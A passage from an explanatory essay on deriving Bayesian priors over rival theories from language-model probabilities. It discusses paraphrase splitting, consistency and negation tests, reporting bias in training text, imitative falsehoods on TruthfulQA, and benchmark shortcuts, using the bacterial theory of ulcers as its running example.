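The last term in the formula must be supplied separately. Srey and colleagues set it to zero, which assumes that half of all claims are true. When they changed the share of false claims but kept the term at zero, the average gap between stated and actual accuracy rose from 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Using the correct share reduced the gap to as little as 0.04, but nobody knows what share of newly proposed theories is true.

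### Adding up the paraphrases

The direct answer to competition is to add the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) does this to measure how unsure a model is of its answers. The method samples a number of answers, groups them by meaning, and calculates

P(meaning) = sum of P(wording) over the group

semantic entropy = − sum over meanings of P(meaning) × log P(meaning)

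Entropy is 0 if one meaning has all the probability and grows as the probability is divided among more meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a variant that uses the share of samples in each group in place of P(meaning) when a provider doesn't disclose token probabilities.

The sum is the right quantity in principle, but someone has to decide which wordings belong in it. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), a smaller language model compares each answer with a representative of an existing group, and the answer joins the group if each implies the other. "Helicobacter pylori", the bacterium that causes most ulcers, would fail this test against "bacteria", because the name implies the general term but not the reverse. It would form a separate group, splitting the bacterial explanation again. Whoever builds the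 prior has to decide whether the hypothesis is "some bacterium" or "this bacterium", and no automatic grouping can make that choice. Also, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, the full list of synonyms is rarely known.

A true-or-false verdict avoids the sum, because only the answer words compete. But the builder still has to choose a wording for the prompt.

### Tests that a usable prior must pass

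Whatever the readout, its numbers have to satisfy two conditions before Bayes' rule can use them. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states one of them as an invariance requirement, and *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) tests the other:

P(h) = P(h′) whenever h and h′ mean the same

P(h) + P(not h) = 1

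Both tests are easy to run because they don't require knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure a failure by the guaranteed profit per unit staked that a bettor could make from it. For two paraphrases, the profit is half the gap between their probabilities, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 give a profit of 0.10. For a claim and its negation, it is half the difference between their total probability and 1.

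Across 15 models that forecast stock returns, this profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more consistent forecasts were generally more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase inconsistency tenfold.

Passing a consistency test is necessary but proves little by itself. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a system that gives each of three rival labels a probability of 1/3, and each negation 2/3, is consistent but gives no information about which label is correct.

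### How far the scores move

Negation causes the largest failures. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that in 2023 tests, larger models could be even less sensitive to "not" than smaller ones until developers trained them to follow instructions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that when a question was negated, recent models still repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain.

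Li and colleagues measured how wording affects the probabilities given by Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 items with three possible labels, they asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. The table shows how far the sum of those two probabilities was from 1, on average, for each model.

| Readout | Average distance from 1 |
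|---|---|
| Qwen, probability of "yes" as first word | 0.293 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 |
| Jev | 0.064 |

With the first-word readout, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For one label, it gave the statement an average probability of 0.11 and the negation 0.42. Its stated probabilities leaned towards accepting both, so much of the error comes from the readout rather than a fixed judgment in the model. Li and colleagues ran Qwen without reasoning, and they cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed the negation test almost perfectly.

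Even Jev failed another test that matters for rival theories, which is whether the probabilities of competing answers add up to 1. When asked about three labels one at a time, Jev gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, while Qwen's first-word probabilities added up to 0.71. Switching between yes/no and multiple-choice questions also changed the probability of the same label, by 0.09 for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen. Stated confidence can be even less stable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.126 between two formats for stating confidence.

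The order of the options can also change the score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows a model each pair of options in both orders and counts how often it picks the first option and how often it picks the second. The model is biased toward a position if the counts differ, and only unstable if they are equal but its choice still changes. Anyone who asks a model to choose between two theories can run the same check with one extra call.

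Rewording the question has a smaller effect on the best recent models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven of them for the probability of a claim, and separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it, such as the probability that a source is careful and the probability of the claim if it is. The direct and calculated answers should match. Potash repeated some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". The gap between the two answers varied across wordings by about a quarter of a bit for GPT-6.1 Sol, half a bit for Claude Opus 5.5 and just under one bit for Claude Haiku 5.5. These differences are far smaller than the 16 bits by which eight extra tokens can lower raw text probability. However, Potash reworded only the question, not the claim.

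The evidence on technical versus everyday phrasing is less direct. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the stability of true-or-false judgments in 21 models, and in 15 of them the unstable cases included statements about rare or obscure concepts. This suggests that a theory phrased in specialist vocabulary will get a less stable score, though the instability may come from unfamiliar subject matter rather than wording.

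The phrase that introduces a claim can also change how a model responds to it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested whether ten models could confirm that a speaker holds a belief. When the speaker used "vaguely remember", the models were 50 percentage points more accurate on factual beliefs than on false ones. With "seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate on factual beliefs than on false ones. Scientific writing often uses such phrases, so a builder should remove them from a hypothesis before scoring it.

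### Uncertainty about the theory or about the words

When a theory's score varies a good deal across paraphrases, much of the variation may reflect the model's uncertainty about wording rather than about the theory. In the table of ulcer completions, the entropy over strings is about 2.9 bits, counting "anything else" as one string. It falls to 1.3 bits once we group the completions by meaning, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty was about how to phrase the two theories. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) makes the same distinction between uncertainty over meaning and over phrasing.

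Potash asked each question in several wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had gaps of the same average size, 0.26 in log-odds, and similar variation across wordings. GLM's gaps were scattered around zero, so averaging over several wordings would remove most of them. Gemini's were scattered around other values, so its answers contradicted each other however Potash phrased the question. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth.

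Averaging a hypothesis's score over paraphrases is worth doing because it reduces noise from the wording. It does not remove errors that all the prompts share. A model can give every paraphrase the same wrong score, so a small spread is only weak evidence that the score is right.

A large spread can also mean that the paraphrases don't state the same theory. "Bacteria cause ulcers" could mean that they cause some ulcers, most of them or all of them, and a rewording that settles on one of these readings should get a different probability. Averaging the scores would then mix three hypotheses into one number. It is better to write out each reading and score it as a separate hypothesis.

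## How often a claim is written and how likely it is to be true

Even if the builder of a prior combines every phrasing of a theory into one total, that total still comes from a model trained to predict text. It therefore largely follows textual prevalence, which is how often people assert the theory in the training text. Prevalence is evidence of truth to the extent that people would have written something else if the theory were false. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliable the writers are and whether they reached their conclusions independently, neither of which can be determined from the share of pages that make the claim.

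### Sixty pages against forty

Suppose a hundred pages discuss a claim that starts at even odds. Sixty assert it, forty deny it, and each page has a 60% chance of being right. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the claim a probability of 60%.

Bayes' rule gives a different answer. A page asserts the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each assertion multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each denial divides them by 1.5. If the pages are all independent, forty of the assertions cancel the forty denials and twenty are left over:

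1.5^60 / 1.5^40 = 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300

The odds are then about 3,300 to 1 for the claim.

Now suppose the sixty pages all copy one original, while the forty copy four separate originals. A page that copies an article without checking it would do so whether or not the article was right, so the copies add no evidence. That leaves one assertion and four denials, and the odds are 1.5^3, or about 3.4 to 1, against the claim.

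| How the hundred pages came about | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 3,300 to 1 for | over 99.9% |
| Independent, each right 51% of the time | 2.2 to 1 for | 69% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 3,300 to 1 against | under 0.1% |
| Copies of five originals, each right 60% of the time | 3.4 to 1 against | 23% |

If 60 pages support a theory and 40 reject it, a model that matches these frequencies gives the theory a probability of 60%, regardless of how reliable or independent the pages are. With even prior odds and independent pages, that is the correct posterior only if each page is right about 50.5% of the time. With 600 pages against 400, the model still gives 60%, but if the pages are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the odds for the theory are about 10^35 to 1.

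Copying is usually partial, because some writers check a claim before repeating it, so the right answer usually lies somewhere between the first row and the last. Some older evidence suggests that repetition adds little. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) discusses Knext, a program that extracted general claims about the world from large collections of text. In a test of 480 of its claims, people rated claims as more acceptable if the program had found them at least twice rather than once, but finding a claim more often than that made almost no difference. Some of the repetition was plainly worthless as evidence, such as the repeated mentions of the film *True Lies* from which the program extracted the claim that lies may be true.

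Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting only distinct references. Song lyrics that appear on a thousand websites would then count once, but a textbook's claim would still count again in every textbook that paraphrases it. Correcting for this would require knowing where each writer got the claim, and writers rarely say.

### What training does with contradictory text

The 60% figure assumes that the model matches frequencies. Training may instead favor the truth, since true statements fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error, so a model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

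When the errors were random, the largest of Krestnikov's four main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a 59% share. The three smaller models gave it no advantage. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 44% and 49% at every size. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and so benefited from the length penalty. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was about 5 points above 50% when the errors were chosen unpredictably and 7 points below it when they were chosen by a pattern that the model could learn.

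In an exception to this pattern, a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution lost slightly to the correct solution, which got about 56% in the 86-million-parameter model.

These percentages count every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, and on that test the same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution 87% of the time. According to Krestnikov, most of the difference arises because many possible errors share the probability of being wrong, much as the bacterial theory's wordings shared its probability. Earlier studies may therefore have overstated how well models pick out the truth from contradictory text.

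The stress theory of ulcers, like most popular misconceptions, resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, because doctors all made the same mistake and built on it. If Krestnikov's results carry over, training would do little to correct such a theory beyond what its frequency implies. Whether they do is quite uncertain, because a model trained on all of medicine can learn many other facts that bear on ulcers, and a small model trained on algebra has nothing comparable.

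### What people leave out

The example so far does not account for reporting bias, Gordon and Van Durme's term for people's tendency to write about what is notable and leave out what everyone knows. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". The knowledge-extraction system Knext produced the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but produced the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. A prior based on those counts would make having a spleen about 600 times less probable than having eyes.

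Text about crashes shows the same distortion, and here the real frequencies are known. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event in which the plane was damaged. Yet plane crashes appeared more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes in the web text.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people try to be as informative as necessary and no more, so they mention a man with one leg but not a man with two. People also write about what they care about, even when it is unsurprising, and leave out unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's arm. Cyc, an early knowledge base that people had filled largely by hand, reportedly concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had records only of famous people from that time.

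How often a claim is written is still some evidence of whether it is true. Knext, a program that extracts claims from text, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The correct claim is more common, but a prior proportional to these counts would give the geocentric theory a probability of 28%. Some of the 126 probably came from fiction, or from sentences that the program parsed incorrectly, such as denials of the theory.

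Reporting bias makes a claim's absence from text hard to interpret. The assumptions that all ulcer researchers share are among the least likely to be stated explicitly, while a surprising result attracts headlines and rebuttals. However, text can imply beliefs without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often do. Similarly, a paper comparing antibiotics for ulcers presupposes the bacterial theory.

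A model that picks up such traces could do better than the counts. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models can partly overcome the bias. But they separated impossible events from possible ones better than likely events from unlikely ones, because text almost never describes impossible events and describes unlikely ones too often. If the same is true of theories, a language-model prior will be better at rejecting nonsense than at the harder and more useful job of ranking serious rivals.

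*The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's color less often when it has one typical color. Smaller models of the time amplified this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that much larger models, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, could largely recover typical colors.

People seldom write image captions that count objects, say what is absent or describe where things are in relation to each other. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions, contained usable information about spatial relations, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%. Open models that learn from pictures paired with text scored on average 54 points below people on tests of counting, negation and spatial relations. More data,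 larger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap, but captions from annotators who were told to include the missing information did help.

The two results may differ because writers mention the color of a banana somewhere, such as in a recipe or a children's book, but nobody writes down how many people stood behind a particular field. By that reasoning, a model could recover a neglected scientific fact if other text depends on it, but otherwise more text of the same kind won't help.

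### Probable answers to questions with one right answer

Text probability also affects answers to questions where it should be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do simple tasks with one right answer, such as decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They varied how probable the right answer was as text. Some answers were ordinary sentences from a news site, and others were sentences with unlikely words swapped in and the word order scrambled.

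GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% when it was a low-probability one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for high-probability answers and 53% for low-probability ones. Its errors were sometimes fluent English with almost no connection to the message. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

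McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If the coded text is the data and the decoded message is the hypothesis, then

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

For a perfect decoder, only one message could have produced the code, so the prior P(message) doesn't matter. A model with a shaky grasp of the cipher gives some likelihood to wrong messages too, and the prior then helps to decide between them. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the model's estimates make the code 100 times more probable under the right message than under a commonplace rival, but the rival is 1,000 times more probable as text. The wrong message then wins by 10 to 1. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model carries out this calculation, only that its behavior should look as if it did.)

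The same thing could happen when a model reads a study. If the model underestimates how strongly the results favor the unpopular theory, it will still favor the popular one, even though the data should have settled the question.

Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The model's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks that varied the answer's probability. How common the task was mattered much less than it had for earlier models. For example, o1-preview built acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first, although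 it used far more tokens to do so.

o1-preview dates from September 2024, and its accuracy says little about current models. A model that can run code can also avoid the problem entirely, as McCoy and colleagues suggest, because a short program decodes an improbable message as easily as a probable one. No such program exists for judging whether bacteria cause ulcers, so text probability can still influence that answer.

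A cipher can also expose a model's prior directly, if the coded text contains no message. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) generated 200 strings of random letters. They told each model that the string was text in a Caesar (shift) cipher and asked for the shift as a number from 0 to 25. They then read off the probability of each of the 26 answers and fitted the single prior that best explained all the responses. A random string may happen to look more like English under some shift, but this should average out over many strings, so a model with no preference would give each shift about 4%.

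Cheng and colleagues tested three small models, and each had a different, uneven prior. Google's Gemma 3 models put most of their probability on a few shifts, mostly low ones, and the 4-billion-parameter version had one dominant peak. The researchers tentatively suggest that this peak reflects the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more evenly and gave more of it to high shifts.

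A preference for 3 would be sensible if the question is which shift a person chose, because people who write about ciphers favor certain shifts. Prevalence is a good prior when the hypothesis is about what people write or do. It would be a mistake to use the same numbers as a prior for something people don't control. The experiment also can't show whether a peak comes from knowledge about ciphers or from a general habit of answering with small numbers. Someone could check by asking the same models for a number from 0 to 25 without mentioning a cipher.

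### The "average of the internet" dispute

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model learns a conditional distribution, so its probabilities depend on the context and it has no single average answer. The distribution includes rare patterns as well as common ones, and prompts, sampling settings, retrieval and search can all bring out the rare ones. If a model were just "the average of the internet", as people sometimes claim, it would be useless as a source of priors for any theory that most people reject.

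Lin blames bland output mostly on product choices. One is temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's word probabilities. If a model gives a claim 60% and its denial 40%, a temperature of 1 keeps those probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales them to 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0 the model asserts the claim every time. Asking for one answer at a time also narrows the range, as it did with the travel destinations. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found the same effect when GPT-4.1-mini drew samples from a distribution.

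The best support for Lin's reply comes from systems that combine a model with a search. AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly proposes and improves programs, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. Lin notes that this works best when the candidates can be checked against explicit criteria. He also cites an experiment suggesting that ordinary use leads to sameness. Readers judged stories written with a model's help to be more creative individually, but the stories were more similar to one another.

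Lin is right that a model need not repeat the majority view. A prompt can get it to propose a theory it would seldom generate otherwise, but this mainly helps with the proposal distribution and doesn't settle how probable the theory is. Suppose a model gives "bacteria" a probability of 2% after "Most doctors think ulcers come from" and 40% after "A microbiology journal reports that ulcers come from". Both may accurately predict text, but neither is the probability that bacteria cause ulcers. Anyone who picks the second prompt is building a judgment about microbiologists into the prior. Labels on the sources of training text would make that judgment explicit, but someone would still have to decide how much to trust each source.

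Retrieval is different because it gives the model new information. Lin cites a test on questions about recent facts in which search results raised GPT-4's accuracy by 33 to 49 percentage points, depending on the comparison. That gain does not justify the probability the model gave before the search.

### What others chose as a reason to agree

A model's answer depends on the context, which may report what other people think. Their agreement is evidence if they have relevant knowledge, and agreement within a large independent group deserves more weight than agreement within a small one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, imitate choices that provide no such evidence.

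In one experiment, researchers invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Each model then chose between a certain 10 units of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either, which was worth the same. In 37.5% of runs, the model took the certain payment when it came in the popular currency but not when it came in the other. When the certain payment was only 5 units, half the lottery's expected value, the share fell to 17%.

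People might have had an unknown reason for liking Tenits, so the first experiment doesn't prove that the models made an error. In the second experiment, the models learned only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would make that choice, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favored the chosen currency about as strongly as in the first experiment, and in every run GPT-4o's written answer treated the choices as a preference for that currency.

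A third experiment varied the number of participants in a fictitious study. The prompts described the participants as either unusually reluctant or unusually willing to risk losses, and the models then chose which gambles to accept. Their choices shifted towards those of the participants, but it made no significant difference whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583. It should have made a large difference. About 60% of participants refused one of the gambles, and with 43 participants that is only 1.3 standard errors from an even split, which chance easily produces, while with 10,583 it is about 21 standard errors.

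Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models abstracts of real research that described avoiding losses as a bias. GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains without an abstract, and 1.79 times as heavily after reading one that reported a strong bias in people. This result is weaker than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, and they could follow that instruction by imitating the participants.

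These experiments all concern preferences between sums of money, and a model might treat reports about a factual question differently. They still give builders a reason to leave phrases like "most researchers believe" out of a prompt that asks for a prior, because the model may otherwise count the same majority twice, once through the training text and once through the prompt. Changing the question format can also help. When GPT-4o answered all the gambles together instead of one at a time, it followed the crowd only where doing so cost nothing.

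## Common misconceptions that models repeat

If people write a false claim more often than the truth, a model gets better at its training task by giving the false claim a higher probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called the resulting false answers imitative falsehoods. Suppose that after "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you", the training text continues with a warning about arthritis 60% of the time and with a statement that nothing happens 10% of the time. A small model that has learned little might give each continuation 5%. A model that matches the training frequencies exactly gives the misconception 6 to 1 odds over the truth.

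Some model errors come from ignorance rather than from repeating a misconception. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for 1,241 × 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. People who write out a multiplication mostly get it right, so a better text predictor should make this kind of mistake less often. Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models to do better at arithmetic. They also expected larger models to do worse on popular myths, which people often repeat in writing, and called this inverse scaling.

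### The 2021 experiment

Lin and colleagues' TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model first.

They scored the models in two ways. In the generation task, the model wrote an answer and a person judged whether it asserted anything false. "No comment" counted as true, so the judges also recorded whether each answer was informative. In the multiple-choice task, they computed the text probability of each reference answer and reported the share assigned to the true ones. This task is more relevant to priors because it applies the text-probability readout to misconceptions.

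A human participant with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, scored 58%. On the multiple-choice version, no model did significantly better than random guessing. The table shows how GPT-3's written answers changed with model size under the standard prompt.

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
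|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |

The larger models gave fewer true answers, but many of the smallest model's true answers were uninformative. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both true and informative changed little after the first increase in model size. But larger models also did worse on multiple-choice questions, which don't allow uninformative answers.

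Lin and colleagues also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage by keeping the questions it got wrong. On the 380 questions they had not tried on it, its average truth score was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the smallest model and 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Truthfulness therefore still declined with model size on these questions, but by less, and the decline stopped before the largest model.

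To check whether odd phrasing caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these controls. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores, and larger models still did worse. The GPT-Neo/J models, which were trained on different text and were not used to choose the questions, also did worse at larger sizes. Together these results make imitation the best explanation for most of the errors, though Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses related to meaning.

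### Scores since then

The trend reversed fairly quickly. An appendix to *TruthfulQA* reports that several newer models, including one that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences, improved with size again. They improved so slowly that a straight-line extrapolation put a model with 10^20 parameters at only 48%, though Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice. By January 2025, *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA*, by Evans, Chua and Lin, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a revised version of the benchmark. It also reported that inverse scaling no longer seemed to hold even for base models, which have had no tuning.

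Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how often the Qwen2.5 base models choose a false answer over the true one by showing them both answers and comparing the probabilities of the two answer letters. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, chose the false answer 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The largest, with 72 billion, chose it 12% of the time.

Smaller models can still score worse on TruthfulQA as they grow. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared public scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell with size up to some point and then rose. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and families with heavily curated training data, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no decline. Amin emphasizes a correlation of −0.989 between TruthfulQA and a test of common-sense reasoning in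 eight small models, but any two scores that move steadily with size in opposite directions will have a strong negative correlation.

The U shape may arise because small models learn the myth, while larger ones also learn from articles debunking it. But GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was far past all these turning points and still did badly. Training data therefore probably matters as much as size, and newer data may include the benchmark itself.

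### Shortcuts and leaked answers

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA often listed several wrong answers that paraphrased each other, so a model could score well by picking the odd one out. Evans and colleagues replaced it with a choice between one true and one false answer. Models did about equally well on both versions, which suggests that they had not been relying on this trick.

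The new version has a different fault, which is that an answer's wording can hint at whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy. The word "no" appeared in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones. A small language model trained by other researchers on the answers alone reached 83%.

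A bias toward denial is partly unavoidable in a test of myths, because the right reply to a myth is usually a denial. But a model could then score well by learning to deny surprising claims, which would make it a bad prior over theories. The claim that bacteria cause ulcers was once surprising, and it is true. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new questions in which the false answer began with a negation and the true one was a plain positive statement. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on the full benchmark got only 27% of these right, well below chance. Training it on a cleaned set of 476 question pairs raised this to 45%, still below chance.

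Leaked answers are harder to fix. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that tests like TruthfulQA depend on the model never having seen the questions, which have been public since 2021. Canale did not check for leaks, and Namjoo and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of leaks from ability. A model can answer all 817 questions correctly by memorising the answer key, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would weigh a new theory.

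### Folk beliefs, outdated medicine and errors that experts share

A false belief can be common in training text for different reasons, and these matter differently to someone building a prior.

| Kind of error | Current expert text | Benchmark's answer key | Result for a model that repeats the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk belief that experts reject | Correct | Correct | Loses marks |
| Outdated expert belief | Mostly correct | Correct, if recent | Loses marks |
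| Error that current experts share | Wrong | Wrong | Gains marks |

TruthfulQA mostly tests folk beliefs. Similar errors appear in health advice. *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* reports that when a model accepted a claim that experts judged false, the cause was often a popular but unverified health idea.

Outdated expert beliefs are harder for a model to reject, because old textbooks and journals present them in the same careful style as the newer work that replaced them. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight popular models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, and the models agreed more with the old answers than with the new ones. In the models' explanations, the most common reason for a wrong answer was an outdated reference, often a review many years old. *Same child, different risk* cites another case, in which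 four major commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) seems to point the opposite way. It took multiple-choice questions about current medical guidelines and changed the year, so that the right answer came from an earlier guideline. Depending on the model, accuracy on the changed questions was only 25% to 54% of accuracy on the originals. Perhaps a major new guideline attracts enough text to outweigh what was written about its predecessor, while a reversal on a narrower question gets less attention. Both results fit a model that has learned claims but little about when people believed them. The prior of such a model would depend on how much text each period produced.

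Models may fail to update an old recommendation even when the prompt includes the new evidence. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gave models an old recommendation, the evidence from the updated guideline and the year of each, and explicitly asked for an updated recommendation. The study's main analysis of failures used this condition, in which the model had all the information it needed.

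A benchmark of misconceptions cannot detect an error that current experts share, because the experts supply the answers. Lin and colleagues attached a source, such as a Wikipedia page, to every TruthfulQA question. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) took their myths from a list by Germany's public health institution and had two medical experts rate the replies of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. These are sensible ways to find out whether a model repeats a myth. But a test built the same way when doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid would have listed "bacteria cause ulcers" as a misconception. A model that repeated the stress theory would have scored higher than one that gave the bacterial theory a fair chance.

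Having more people check TruthfulQA's answer key doesn't help much, because they can't catch errors they share with it. Two outside researchers each disagreed with about 6% or 7% of the answers they looked at, but those figures leave out any shared errors, which only later evidence can reveal. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with current experts. That is useful in a prior, but the score doesn't show how the model does where those experts are wrong, which is where a new theory is most valuable.

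### Better knowledge or better answers

Newer models could repeat fewer myths because they learned more from their training text, or because developers trained them to give truthful answers. Evans and colleagues found that base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so tuning evidently accounts for part of the improvement.

Canale's experiments suggest that much of what tuning adds is not new facts. He trained small add-ons to the Qwen2.5 base models on some categories of TruthfulQA and tested them on others, so the models could not simply learn the test answers. Larger models needed fewer examples to bring their false answers down to 10%, though part of this advantage came from starting closer to the target. In a separate experiment, he trained the models to give safer answers to questions about seeking power, wealth and survival, and their false answers on TruthfulQA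 fell by 14 percentage points on average. Nothing in that training was about knuckles or mirrors. (Canale cautions that some of the gains may come from getting used to two-choice questions.)

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. In a case study of Llama 3.1 8B, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the base model's direction could flip the tuned model's true-or-false answers as effectively as the tuned model's own direction. Tuning seems to have changed how the model used a distinction it had already learned from text.

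A base model can therefore encode which claims are true and still give the false ones a high text probability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on statements about which languages people speak. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy. But the model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability when the preceding sentences were false instead of true. Changing only the surrounding text shifted the probability by roughly two bits, as much as one of the studies in the ulcer example.

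A myth's text probability can quite likely stay high after the chat answer becomes correct, but the evidence is indirect. Canale's 12% error rate came from a base model, but his prompt showed both answers and asked for a letter, which is closer to asking which answer is true than to scoring a sentence on its own. A direct test would score "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and its denial as separate texts in a base model, correct for their different lengths, and then ask the tuned version of the same model which is true. Without that test, a builder can't use a correct chat answer as evidence that a prior taken from text probabilities is sound.

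The choice of base model also matters more than ordinary test scores suggest. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the open OLMo3 models saved at different points in training. Each prompt gave examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, and the model then judged common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Accuracy jumped up and down between copies, even though scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. In a related arithmetic test with a tempting wrong pattern, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within 40 billion tokens, in a training run of trillions of tokens. Priors taken from neighbouring copies of the same model could therefore give quite different weights to a theory that sounds false but is true.

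## Rarely written facts and ideas

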